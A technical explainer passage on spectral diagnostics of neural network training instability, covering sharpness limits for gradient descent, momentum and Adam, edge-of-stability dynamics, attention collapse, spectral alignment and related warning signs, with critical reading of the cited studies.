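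**Aspect ratio.** The shape of a matrix affects its spectrum even when its entries have the same distribution. For pure noise with $\sigma = 0.02$, the largest singular value is 1.92 in a 4,096 × 1,024 matrix and 2.56 in a square matrix of side 4,096. The smallest singular value in the narrow matrix is 0.64, so the ratio of largest to smallest is 3. In the square matrix the smallest is nearly zero, which makes the ratio enormous. Dividing each layer's largest singular value by its noise edge, the largest singular value expected from noise alone, makes layers of different shapes easier to compare.

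**Low precision.** The finite-difference formula estimates curvature poorly if $\varepsilon$ is too large, because the curvature changes over the step, or too small, because rounding error dominates. Granziol and Juarev's theory suggests an $\varepsilon$ between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$ in single precision. In their tests on the 160-million-parameter model, however, outliers were clear only between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$. At $10^{-5}$ and at $10^{-2}$ they vanished, and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. Several values are therefore worth trying before concluding that a model has no outliers.

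The number format of the weights also matters. A random unit vector over 160 million weights has entries of about $8 \times 10^{-5}$, so $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ moves each weight by about $8 \times 10^{-9}$. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring single-precision numbers are $1.9 \times 10^{-9}$ apart. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, they are $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ apart, so rounding erases the change.

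Rounding also makes the Lanczos vectors lose their orthogonality, which produces "ghosts", or repeated copies of eigenvalues already found. Someone counting outliers might mistake these for separate directions. *Analysis of stochastic Lanczos quadrature for spectrum approximation* (2021) notes that the density estimate still seems to converge, although the algorithm wastes rounds on the copies. The optional third step of the algorithm fixes this but requires storing every vector, which took Meterez and colleagues about 750 gigabytes spread over 16 processors. Storing the vectors in a 16-bit format hurt their accuracy, whereas Granziol and Juarev found bfloat16 storage adequate. This may be because Meterez and colleagues were trying to resolve far smaller eigenvalues.

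**Unconverged iterations.** An estimate that has stopped changing may still be wrong. A better test is the residual $\|Av - \lambda v\|$, where $v$ is the current unit vector and $\lambda$ the current estimate. For a symmetric matrix, some eigenvalue lies within that distance of $\lambda$. In the worked example, the residual is 0.6 at the estimate of 2.8 and 0.22 at 2.976, both larger than the actual error. A small residual doesn't establish that the eigenvalue is the largest. Starting from $(1, -1)$, power iteration gives an estimate of 1 with a residual of zero, and in exact arithmetic it stays there. A random start makes this unlikely, and agreement between two or three random starts makes it less likely still.

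## Setting the step size: curvature and unstable training

At each step, gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient by a multiple $\eta$, the step size. The curvature of the loss limits how large $\eta$ can be. In the simplest case there is one weight $\theta$ and a quadratic loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\theta^2$ with its minimum at zero. The gradient is $\lambda\theta$, so one step gives

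$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\lambda\theta_t = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta_t.$$

The error shrinks as long as $|1 - \eta\lambda| < 1$, which for positive curvature means $\lambda < 2/\eta$. Dividing the curvature by this limit gives a spectral stress of $\eta\lambda/2$. For a curvature of 50:

| Step size | Error multiplied by | Stress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Halves each step |
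| 0.02 | 0 | 0.5 | Reaches the minimum at once |
| 0.03 | −0.5 | 0.75 | Halves, changing sides |
| 0.04 | −1 | 1 | Jumps back and forth forever |
| 0.05 | −1.5 | 1.25 | Grows by half each step |

In the last row, ten steps multiply the error by 58 and the loss by more than 3,300.

With many weights, each eigenvector of the Hessian acts as a separate one-weight problem with its own eigenvalue. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* with eigenvalues of 20 and 1. At a step size of 0.09, the error shrinks in both directions. At 0.11, it grows by 20% a step along the first eigenvector while still shrinking along the second, so the sharpness alone sets the limit on the step size. Along an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue, the weights drift away at any step size, but this movement lowers the loss,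 and the limit does not account for it.

### Limits for momentum and Adam

Heavy-ball momentum keeps a running sum of gradients, $m_{t+1} = \beta m_t + g_t$, and moves the weights by $-\eta m_{t+1}$. Eliminating $m$ from the one-weight problem gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1 + \beta - \eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \beta\,\theta_{t-1}.$$

Solutions behave like $z^t$, where $z^2 - (1+\beta-\eta\lambda)z + \beta = 0$. As the curvature rises, stability ends when one root reaches $z = -1$, which happens at $\eta\lambda = 2 + 2\beta$. With $\beta = 0.9$, the curvature limit is $3.8/\eta$, nearly twice that of plain gradient descent. The limit is higher because, when the weights oscillate, the momentum carried over from the previous step points opposite to the new gradient step and cancels part of the overshoot.

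Nesterov momentum, which computes the gradient at a look-ahead point, has a lower limit than plain gradient descent. Adam averages past gradients instead of summing them, $m_{t+1} = \beta m_t + (1-\beta) g_t$. This averaging is equivalent to heavy-ball momentum with a step size of $\eta(1-\beta)$, so the limit is ten times that of standard heavy-ball momentum when $\beta = 0.9$.

| Method | Limit | With $\beta = 0.9$ | Stress at $\lambda = 50$, $\eta = 0.05$ |
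|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | $2/\eta$ | $2/\eta$ | 1.25 |
| Heavy-ball momentum | $(2+2\beta)/\eta$ | $3.8/\eta$ | 0.66 |
| Nesterov momentum | $(2+2\beta)/(\eta(1+2\beta))$ | $1.36/\eta$ | 1.84 |
| Averaged momentum, as in Adam | $(2+2\beta)/(\eta(1-\beta))$ | $38/\eta$ | 0.07 |

Adam also divides each weight's update by an entry of the diagonal matrix $P$, which it builds from recent squared gradients. If $P$ stayed fixed, rescaling the weights to $P^{1/2}\theta$ would turn Adam into ordinary averaged momentum on a loss with Hessian $P^{-1/2}HP^{-1/2}$. The limit of $38/\eta$ therefore applies to the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, called the preconditioned sharpness. A weight with curvature 50 and an entry of 0.01 in $P$ has a preconditioned curvature of 5,000. At $\eta = 0.001$ the limit is 38,000 and the stress is 0.13. If the gradients then shrink until the entry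 is 0.001, the stress rises to 1.3, even though the loss surface has not changed.

In practice $P$ changes at every step, so the derivation is only an approximation. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* by training small image networks with Adam, using the full dataset at every step. The preconditioned sharpness settled close to the predicted limit across a range of step sizes and momentum settings, and seven other adaptive methods settled near their own limits. At extremely small step sizes, the preconditioned sharpness sometimes levelled off below the predicted limit.

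Weight decay of strength $\gamma$, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, also lowers the limit. Kalra and colleagues show that $2/\eta$ becomes $2/\eta - \gamma$ in each formula. At a common language-model setting, with $\eta = 0.0004$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, this term falls from 5,000 to 4,999.9, a change too small to matter for monitoring.

### Training at a stress of 1

The classical rule is to keep the stress below 1. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues found that during full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient from the whole dataset, the stress soon rises to 1 or higher, but training still succeeds.

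In one experiment they trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a step size of 0.01, which sets the sharpness limit at 200. Sharpness rose until it reached 200, a tendency they named progressive sharpening. The weights then began to swing along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, as the quadratic predicts. At first the swings were too small to affect the loss, which didn't spike until about 215 steps after the crossing. But the run did not diverge. Sharpness stayed at or slightly above the limit while the loss kept falling overall, with many small rises, a regime they call the edge of stability. When they cut the step size partway through a run, raising the limit from 200 to 300, sharpness immediately began to climb again and stopped at the new limit.

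The same pattern appeared in eleven architectures and in a small transformer trained on text. Sharpness rose less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With the usual loss for classifiers, it dropped at the end of training. The researchers could not explain why sharpness rises.

Training can stay below the limit, but it is very slow. In one experiment, an image network called VGG was trained with almost infinitely small steps, and its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Keeping the stress below 1 throughout would have required a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, the network finished training in 329 steps. Resetting the step size to $1/\lambda$ at every step, which holds the stress at 0.5, did much worse than fixing it at $1/\lambda$ for the initial sharpness and letting the stress rise.

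A stress of 1 marks the point where the quadratic model predicts divergence, but a real network can spend most of its training there. At a stress above 1, the loss may not rise even on the next step. Kalra and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the step size could reach $40/\lambda$, a stress of 20, before a single step increased the loss. Sharpness was already falling at those times.

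### How the network recovers

*Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains what stops the swings. Let $x$ be the displacement along the top eigenvector and $S$ the sharpness. The swing adds about $\tfrac{1}{2}Sx^2$ to the loss. Gradient descent reduces this term partly by moving towards weights where $S$ is smaller. This push towards lower sharpness is negligible while $x$ is small, but it grows with $x^2$.

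Write $y = S - 2/\eta$ for the excess sharpness, $a$ for the rate at which ordinary training raises it, and $b$ for the squared length of the gradient of $S$. Then

$$x_{t+1} \approx -(1 + \eta y_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} \approx y_t + \eta\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}b\,x_t^2\right).$$

These equations produce a cycle:

1. While the swings are small, sharpness climbs steadily.
2. Once it passes $2/\eta$, the swings grow exponentially.
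3. When $|x|$ exceeds $\sqrt{2a/b}$, sharpness starts to fall.
4. Below $2/\eta$ the swings die down, and sharpness begins to climb again.

A two-weight example from Li, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Loss Spike in Training Neural Networks*, shows how this looks from outside. The loss is $f(w,x) = (50w+200)x^2 - w + 5$. Gradient descent lowers it by increasing $w$, which also increases the curvature along $x$, equal to $100w + 400$. With a step size of 0.005 the limit is 400, which the curvature reaches at $w = 0$. Starting there with $x = 0.001$ gives:

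| Steps after crossing | Stress | Size of swing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 65 | 1.08 | 0.14 | 8.7 |
| 77 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 67.8 |
| 87 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 9.4 |

The loss increases more than thirteenfold, although the stress never exceeds 1.08. This small warning appears dozens of steps before the loss peaks. By the peak, the stress is back to 1, so sharpness measured only then would look normal.

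Li and colleagues found a similar sequence in real networks, including a small image classifier and a network with 20 hidden neurons. The loss rose while sharpness was above $2/\eta$ and fell once sharpness dropped below that value. In a real network, training also keeps reducing the loss along the many other directions, so the average loss can keep falling through repeated cycles.

The theory assumes that only one eigenvalue is near the limit. But in the 2021 experiments, the next few eigenvalues also rose to about $2/\eta$. Damian and colleagues leave the case of several unstable directions to later work.

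Adam can also recover by adjusting its preconditioner $P$. In Cohen and colleagues' 2022 experiments with small step sizes, the swings produced large gradients, which increased the entries of $P$ and so lowered the preconditioned sharpness, even as the ordinary sharpness kept rising. At larger step sizes, both fell as the weights moved to a flatter region. A long rise in ordinary sharpness during an Adam run therefore doesn't necessarily mean that training is unstable.

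### Mini-batches change the relevant curvature

In practice almost everyone trains on mini-batches, which are small random samples of the data, and computes each step from the loss on one batch. Training can then diverge even at a step size that is stable for the full data. In the earlier example, two batches each have curvature 10 along a different weight, and they average to a sharpness of 5. At a step size of 0.3, full-batch training has a stress of 0.75 and halves the error each step. But a step on either batch multiplies the error in that batch's weight by −2 and leaves the other weight's error unchanged, so the errors keep growing and training diverges.

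Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, propose a measure that captures this, called batch sharpness:

$$\text{batch sharpness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_B\left[g_B^\top H_B\, g_B\right]}{\mathbb{E}_B\left[\|g_B\|^2\right]}$$

Here $g_B$ and $H_B$ are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on batch $B$. The measure averages the curvature of each batch's loss along the step taken on that batch, giving more weight to batches with large gradients. In the example it equals 10, which gives a stress of 1.5. Computing it requires one Hessian-vector product per batch, without having to find an eigenvector.

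When networks were trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 with plain mini-batch gradient descent, batch sharpness rose to $2/\eta$ and stayed there across step sizes and batch sizes. Full-batch sharpness levelled off below that value, and the smaller the batches, the lower it levelled off. Sometimes a run of unusually sharp batches pushed the weights out of their current region. Batch sharpness then jumped, dropped quickly and began to climb again.

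*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports less clear-cut results. At a step size of 0.01, the limit is 200. With batches of 100, batch sharpness reached about 183 and full-batch sharpness about 200, compared with 208 for full-batch training. Batch sharpness clustered near the limit at all three batch sizes tested, but with batches of 100, full-batch sharpness was closer to it. The gap between the two measures evidently depends on the setting.

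Oscillation in the loss is a poor substitute for either measure. *Edge of (Stochastic) Stability made simple* (Beneventano, 2026) points out that the loss always oscillates in mini-batch training because the gradients are noisy. Andreyev and Beneventano distinguish this harmless oscillation from instability by slightly increasing the step size or slightly reducing the batch size. Oscillations caused by noise grow somewhat and then settle, while those caused by curvature throw the weights out of the region. They also warn about a similar-looking ratio that uses the full-batch Hessian and gradient norm. It stays at $2/\eta$ during any kind of oscillation, even on a simple quadratic where training is nowhere near diverging, so it would constantly give false alarms.

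Mini-batch Adam has no equally exact rule. When Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the large ImageNet dataset, the preconditioned sharpness stayed below $38/\eta$, and it stayed further below with smaller batches. The full-batch limit is therefore best treated as an upper bound, and a mini-batch run can become unstable at a computed stress well under 1.

### Why warm-up helps, and what triggers a spike

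Most large training runs begin with warm-up, in which the step size rises gradually from near zero. Suppose a transformer starts with a preconditioned sharpness of 200,000. At Adam's full step size of 0.001, the limit is 38,000, so the stress is 5.3 and the weights would swing violently. At a tenth of that step size, the limit is 380,000 and the stress is 0.53. As the step size then rises, the limit falls slowly toward the sharpness, and each time the stress slightly exceeds 1, the recovery mechanism has time to reduce the sharpness.

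Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues found in *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (2021) that the largest eigenvalue adapted to the warm-up schedule, both with momentum and with Adam. The later study of adaptive methods examined this effect in translation transformers with a 40,000-step warm-up. With batches of 10,240, preconditioned sharpness rose to the limit and then followed it down for the rest of warm-up. With batches of 1,024, it stayed a little below the limit. One transformer design, known to be harder to train, failed late in warm-up, when both preconditioned sharpness and loss spiked.

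Adam's preconditioner can also trigger loss spikes. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) describes a mechanism similar to the example above, where shrinking gradients raised the stress tenfold on an unchanged loss surface. The paper's stability condition includes Adam's bias correction, a factor of $1/(1-\beta_1^t)$ that compensates for starting the gradient average at zero. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, this factor multiplies the preconditioned curvature by 10 at the first step and by 1.14 at the twentieth, so a monitor that omits it will underestimate the stress at the start of a run.

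Curvature does not explain every loss explosion, and researchers have traced some to the growth of particular weight matrices in the attention layers.

### Measurements on language models

Until recently, most of this evidence came from networks with fewer than about 25 million parameters. In *Taming Curvature*, Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) tracked preconditioned sharpness while training transformers with up to 3 billion parameters. They used power iteration, starting each search from the eigenvector found at the previous training step. On a four-layer transformer small enough for exact calculation, that eigenvector usually turned by less than 0.1 radians per step. Five matrix-vector products starting from the previous eigenvector gave a more accurate estimate than 20 starting from a random vector.

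Three models were trained at a step size of 0.008, twenty times a common setting, to provoke instability. The 8-layer model, with 640 million parameters, trained smoothly. In the 16-layer model, with 1 billion parameters, and the 32-layer model, with 3 billion, curvature surged during warm-up and crossed the stability limit, and training diverged. The surges coincided with the loss spikes, which is good evidence that the link between curvature and instability holds at scale, but doesn't establish how much warning a curvature monitor would give. Depth and parameter count also changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

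In an experiment that comes closer to testing the cause, Ramasinghe and colleagues kept half the layers switched off until warm-up ended, to hold curvature down while the limit was falling, then switched them on in four groups. The 16-layer model trained stably with this method on three text datasets. On one of them, training diverged with the unmodified model and with each of three other stabilising methods. On another, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 25.0 with the new method and 49.9 with the best alternative. The gaps were this wide partly because the step size was extreme. Switching off layers also changes more than the curvature, so the results support the curvature explanation but do not isolate its effect.

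Five products per step is few for an eigenvalue calculation, but if each takes as much work as two or three gradients, measuring at every step on the full batch would multiply the compute needed for training by more than ten. Measuring every hundredth step would add 10% to 15%, but the eigenvector could drift for a hundred steps between measurements, so the warm start would help less.

Critical sharpness, which takes much less compute, is useful here. For plain gradient descent, the stress computed from it is $\eta/\eta_c$, the step size in use divided by the smallest one that would raise the loss. Kalra and colleagues compared it with preconditioned sharpness on a 12-layer language model with about 100 million parameters, trained with Adam and weight decay. Preconditioned sharpness fell during warm-up, stayed at the limit while the step size was constant, and rose again when the step size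 decayed. Critical sharpness followed the same path at a lower level, as expected of an average over many directions. An alarm set at the theoretical limit would therefore go off late or never, so anyone using critical sharpness as an indicator in this role has to fit a lower threshold.

They then measured it on saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. It fell quickly at first, then rose through the rest of pre-training (4 trillion tokens in all) and a further stage of 50 billion tokens. The theory predicts the rise, because the step size was shrinking and the limit was rising. But they used batches 60 times smaller than in the original training, and they had to rebuild Adam's internal averages over 100 steps because the originals were not available. The values therefore can't be used to calculate the stress in the original run, though the trend is probably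 sound.

### A possible precursor from non-normal growth

In *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics*, Souvik Ghosh looked for the temporary growth that momentum can cause even when the spectral radius is below 1. He trained a two-layer network with 241 parameters on an artificial regression task with 500 examples, using heavy-ball momentum of 0.9 and a step size of 0.18. The eigenvector condition number $\kappa(V)$ was mostly between 50 and 500 during the unstable phase, then settled between 10 and 30. The spectral radius stayed between 1.00 and 1.04 throughout.

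The spectral radius can't fall below 1 when the loss is flat in some direction, because each such direction contributes an eigenvalue of exactly 1. This helps explain why the radius barely changed, even when training was calm. A radius of 1.04 still allows substantial growth, since 4% a step compounds to a factor of 23 over 80 steps. The run therefore doesn't test the case the theory addresses, in which disturbances grow even though every eigenvalue predicts decay. In a second run, with momentum of 0.95, the spectral radius did change, rising to 1.28 in the unstable phase and then returning to between 1.00 and 1.01.

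$\kappa(V)$ gave less warning of spikes than sharpness did. It gave none before the first two spikes and 10 to 45 steps before later ones, while sharpness crossed Ghosh's threshold 23 to 85 steps ahead. However, that threshold, 11.1, is the limit for plain gradient descent. The limit for heavy-ball momentum is $3.8/0.18$, or 21.1, so sharpness must have reached it later, if at all.

Under Adam, the computed spectral radius gave no clear signal. It climbed to about 33 while training converged without trouble. Ghosh attributes this to the assumption that $P$ changes slowly. A simpler explanation may be that the matrix left out momentum. If positive curvature produced the radius of 33, the preconditioned sharpness was $34/\eta$. That is above the stability limit of $2/\eta$ without momentum but below the limit of $38/\eta$ with it, so the stress with momentum is 0.89.

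Another problem is that $\kappa(V)$ itself depends on the units chosen for the momentum. For one weight with curvature 10, a step size of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9, $\kappa(V)$ is about 12 if one records the momentum as a sum of gradients and about 1.7 if one records it as the change it makes to the weight, even though the weight follows the same path.

Ghosh repeated the experiment with five random starts, but a gentler opening phase suppressed the spikes, so those runs could not confirm the tenfold separation, which still rests on two runs of one tiny network. The experiment would be worth repeating on larger networks with the correct limit and fixed units. For now, sharpness is the better-supported warning sign of instability.

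## Watching weights and attention during transformer training

Some training failures begin in the attention layers of a transformer, where the product of two weight matrices can grow until nearly every token attends to the same few others. This growth shows up in the singular values of the weights, which take far less computation to measure than the curvature of the loss. But no theory gives the value at which training fails, so these measures are spectral indicators.

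### How attention scores grow out of control

Attention lets each token (a piece of text or a patch of an image) draw information from other tokens. The layer multiplies each token's vector $x_i$ by a matrix $W_q$ to get a query and by a matrix $W_k$ to get a key. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one's query and the other's key, divided by the square root of their dimension $d$:

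$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top M x_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad M = W_q^\top W_k$$

The softmax function then exponentiates a token's scores and divides them by their sum, which gives attention weights that add up to 1. The largest singular value of $M$ puts a ceiling on the scores:

$$|s_{ij}| \le \frac{\sigma_{\max}(M)\,\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Normalisation layers usually keep the lengths of the token vectors within a narrow range, so the ceiling rises roughly in proportion to $\sigma_{\max}(M)$. Suppose a token has attention scores of 2 and 0 with two other tokens. Multiplying $M$ by a constant multiplies both scores by the same constant. In the table, $p$ is the attention weight on the first of these two tokens, and $p(1-p)$ is the rate at which $p$ changes with the gap between the scores.

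| Scale of $M$ | Score gap | $p$ | Entropy | $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |

Entropy measures how widely the attention weights are spread, and it is zero when one token gets all the weight. As entropy falls, training gets almost no gradient from most tokens and a very large one from a few. Where one token clearly dominates, almost no gradient reaches the scores. Where two tokens nearly tie, $p(1-p)$ is still about 0.25, and the gradient passed back to the token vectors includes a factor of $M$, which is now much larger.

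The ceiling is too loose to use as a limit, because real tokens rarely align with the top singular direction well enough to reach it. For 768-dimensional token vectors with unit variance and 64-dimensional heads, it equals $96\,\sigma_{\max}(M)$, so even a top singular value of 1 would allow scores that saturate the softmax.

*Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2025) recorded the growth in ViT-base, an image transformer with 12 blocks. The researchers left out warm-up to make training fail, and tracked 15 norms of weights, activations and gradients. The largest singular value of $M$ rose gradually, then shot up to around 200,000 as the loss diverged. In a successful run with a long warm-up, it settled at a moderate level. Other products of weight matrices in the failed run also grew past 100,000, so the timing of the rise in $M$ doesn't by itself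 show that attention caused the failure.

### Harmless and harmful concentration

Attention entropy was the earlier warning sign. Shuangfei Zhai and colleagues proposed it in 2023 and linked it to the spectral norms of the query and key matrices, according to *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Qi and colleagues later found that entropy can fall almost to zero in a healthy run.

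If each of four tokens attends only to itself, the attention weights form an identity matrix, with zero entropy and rank 4. If all four attend only to the first, the entropy is again zero, but the rank is 1 and every token receives the same information. Qi and colleagues call the first case benign collapse and the second malignant collapse. In benign collapse, the layer just applies a linear map to each token and training continues, whereas training usually crashes after malignant collapse.

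To tell the two apart, they measure how much of the spectrum of $M$ lies in its top $s$ directions:

$$\text{SEC}(d,s) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{s}\sigma_i^2(M)}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^2(M)}$$

Spectral energy concentration (SEC) is the share of energy in the top $s$ directions. In a 64-dimensional head with equal singular values, the top four directions hold 6% of the energy. In the crashed model, fewer than 10 directions held nearly all of it, while in the successful model it was spread across all directions. With $s = 1$, SEC is the reciprocal of the stable rank. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) uses this same ratio for any weight matrix. If a layer's inputs vary equally in all directions, the ratio is the share of output energy along one direction.

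Qi and colleagues explain the concentration as a feedback loop. If $X$ holds the token vectors as columns and $P = X^\top M X$ holds the unscaled scores, the gradient with respect to $M$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial M} = X\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial P}\,X^\top,$$

so its rank can't exceed the rank of $X$. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The token vectors become similar, so $X$ has only a few large directions.
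2. Updates to $M$ fall mostly in those directions and enlarge a few of its singular values.
3. Scores along those directions grow, and most tokens attend to the same few others.
4. Attention adds nearly the same vector to every token, which makes the next layer's inputs more similar still.

They prove that attention collapses with high probability if $X$ has low rank and $M$ has a few singular values far above $\sqrt{d}$. The theorem doesn't quantify "far above."

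A working model can also concentrate its attention on one token. Many language models send much of their attention to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) links these sinks to outlying eigenvalues in the output of attention. A learned gate placed after attention shrank the outliers and left the spacing of the remaining eigenvalues almost unchanged. A long-standing outlier is therefore weaker evidence of trouble than a fast-growing one.

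### Watching which way the inputs point

Qiu and colleagues look for an earlier warning in how a layer's inputs align with its weights. They define Spectral Alignment as the cosine of the angle between an input $h$ to a weight matrix $W$ and the matrix's top left singular vector $u_1$, and compute it for each input in a batch. In a healthy layer, some inputs have positive alignment and others negative. They treat it as a warning when nearly all the alignments have the same sign.

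A first-order calculation shows why this could matter. If $g_i$ is the gradient at the layer's output for input $h_i$, and $v_1$ is the top right singular vector, one step of gradient descent changes the largest singular value by about

$$\Delta\sigma_{\max} \approx -\eta \sum_i (h_i \cdot u_1)(g_i \cdot v_1).$$

The terms can cancel when the alignments have mixed signs. If all the inputs point the same way, one source of cancellation is gone, so the top singular value can grow faster.

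The measure was tested on two language models that were set up to fail. The first was a 12-layer GPT-2 trained in 16-bit precision with Flash Attention, a fast way to compute attention. Its loss exploded near step 11,000 because of a known numerical problem. The second was Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained at five times the step size of a stable run. It failed near step 647.

| Indicator | GPT-2 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
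| Mean alignment | Below −0.2 by step 6,671; near 0 in the stable run | About −0.2 by step 76; near 0 in the stable run |
| Spectral norm of weights | Abnormal growth from about step 8,000 | Only about 2.5 before failure, against a harmless 7.5 in GPT-2 |
| Spectral norm of gradients | Fell from 0.08 to 0.01 | About 0.01 in both runs |
| Largest activation | Separated early from the stable run | Close to the stable run until just before failure |
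| Stable rank of weights | About 9 in both runs | About 400, then a sharp drop just before failure |

The lead time was about 4,300 steps for GPT-2 and 570 for Qwen. In GPT-2, the warning from alignment came about 1,300 steps before the one from the spectral norm. Encouragingly, the same pattern preceded two quite different failures. Computing the measure takes only a few rounds of power iteration per matrix.

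However, the researchers chose which layers to examine after seeing where spectral norms had grown abnormally. Someone monitoring a new run would have to watch every layer, which would create many more chances of a false alarm. Two failed runs and two stable ones are too few to establish how often false alarms would occur.

The proof also differs from the experiments in assuming that inputs are almost parallel to $u_1$, with a cosine near 1 or −1. At a cosine of −0.2, only 4% of an input's squared length lies along $u_1$. This is still far more than chance, since a random vector in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.04 in either direction. It would be safer to track the share of inputs on the majority side than the mean, because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary and may flip between measurements.

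### A risk score before training starts

Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling aims to identify risky networks before the first update. Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, treat the layers of a transformer as successive time steps of a system. The name refers to the Koopman operator, a way of describing nonlinear systems with linear maps. For each layer:

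1. Run a set of inputs through the untrained network and record the vectors that enter and leave the layer.
2. Rescale the entering vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, and apply the same rescaling to the leaving vectors.
3. Find the matrix that best maps the first set to the second by least squares.
4. Compute the share of its eigenvalues with absolute values between 0.90 and 1.05.

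Kim and colleagues call this share the near-unit mass. They reason that disturbances along these directions pass through the layer with little damping, so noise from large training steps can persist through the network.

The score was compared with later divergence in 214 small transformers trained on a memory task. The runs covered five ways of normalising activations, plus a design with no normalisation.

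| Normalisation | Runs | Diverged | Near-unit mass | Spectral radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 96.4% | 0.80 | 1.11 |
| Post-LN | 69 | 0% | 0.66 | 7.48 |
| Pre-LN | 25 | 0% | 0.16 | 2.29 |
| RMSNorm | 12 | 0% | 0.16 | 2.28 |
| SubLN | 12 | 0% | 0.13 | 2.23 |
| DeepNorm | 12 | 0% | 0.00 | 3.94 |

A randomly chosen run that diverged had a higher near-unit mass than a randomly chosen stable run 99.5% of the time. The corresponding figure was 75.8% for the best gradient-based baseline, a count of loss spikes over the first 500 steps, and 84.5% for the spectral radius at initialisation.

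But every failure came from the design without normalisation. A rule based only on whether a network had normalisation layers would score 98.9%, counting ties as half. The experiment therefore doesn't show that near-unit mass adds much to what an engineer could tell from the design. A better test would be whether near-unit mass can predict which runs of a single design will fail.

The spectral radius was lowest in the design that failed and highest in one that never failed, which also goes against the rule that values above 1 are dangerous. An eigenvalue above 1 in a single layer doesn't imply unlimited growth, because a signal passes through each layer only once and normalisation rescales the activations along the way.

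An alarm level fitted to these small networks may not work for others, either. In the trained language model LLaMA-2-7B, near-unit mass averaged 0.74 in the early layers and 0.61 in the late ones, far above the 0.16 of small untrained networks with the same type of normalisation. In the version published in August 2026, Kim and colleagues describe the measure as a risk score and calibrate it separately on held-out runs when they need probabilities.

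### Falling stable rank and spiky matrices

*Dispelling the Curse of Singularities in Neural Network Optimizations* (2026) studies the feedback between weights and representations over a whole training run. It tracks the stable rank of each weight matrix, the stable rank of the average token representations, and the cosine between the top singular vectors of the two. The paper's analysis of a one-layer transformer predicts that gradient updates will lower both stable ranks and bring the top singular vectors closer together.

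In a 12-layer transformer trained at a step size of 0.0002, the loss jumped from 4 to 7 near step 85,800. Both stable ranks dropped sharply and the gradient norm spiked at about the same time. At half that step size, training was stable even though both ranks fell steeply early on and stayed low. A low stable rank is therefore normal in this model, and only the later sudden drop accompanied failure. The plots don't establish that this drop comes early enough before the loss jump to be a useful warning. The paper's own alarm doesn't use the spectrum and goes off when the gradient norm is far above its running average.

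*Learning in Transformers under Spectral Constraints* finds a similar change in two matrices, the attention output projection and the down-projection at the end of each feed-forward block. Early in training, their top singular values grow rapidly compared with the rest of the spectrum. The harm is slower learning, which can happen without a loss explosion, so an alarm calibrated on training crashes could miss it.

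The paper reports that the Muon optimiser suppresses the spikes in these matrices, whereas AdamW (Adam with a standard form of weight decay) does not. Muon does this by replacing each update to a weight matrix with one that has the same singular vectors but nearly equal singular values. Stabilising just these two kinds of matrices early in training sped up learning with both optimisers, which suggests that the spikes contribute to the slowdown.

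### Holding the spectrum down

If a spectral change causes failure, preventing the change should prevent the failure. Qi and colleagues tried this by limiting how fast weight matrices could grow. For a weight matrix $W$ and an update $U$,

$$\sigma_{\max}(W - \eta U) \le \sigma_{\max}(W) + \eta\,\sigma_{\max}(U).$$

Their optimiser reduces the step size $\eta$ whenever $\eta\,\sigma_{\max}(U)$ exceeds a small fraction $\tau$ of $\sigma_{\max}(W)$. With $\tau = 0.004$, a weight matrix's spectral norm takes at least 174 steps to double. Five transformers with 50 to 307 million parameters trained this way without warm-up, whereas ordinary training without warm-up crashed. Results were close to those of training with warm-up. For example, ViT-base reached 80.6% accuracy without warm-up and 80.2% with it.

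This supports their account but doesn't rule out the curvature explanation, because a smaller step size also raises the curvature limit. The rule also applies to weight matrices in general, so it can't show that the product of query and key weights in particular mattered.

Kim and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss that discourages eigenvalues above 1.05 and steers near-unit mass towards a range of 0.3 to 0.5. They tested it on networks without normalisation, at high step sizes, with 24 runs per method. Sixteen runs diverged without control, and 14 diverged with gradient clipping at a norm of 1. Ten runs failed with spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, so limiting the size of the weights did not prevent failure on its own.

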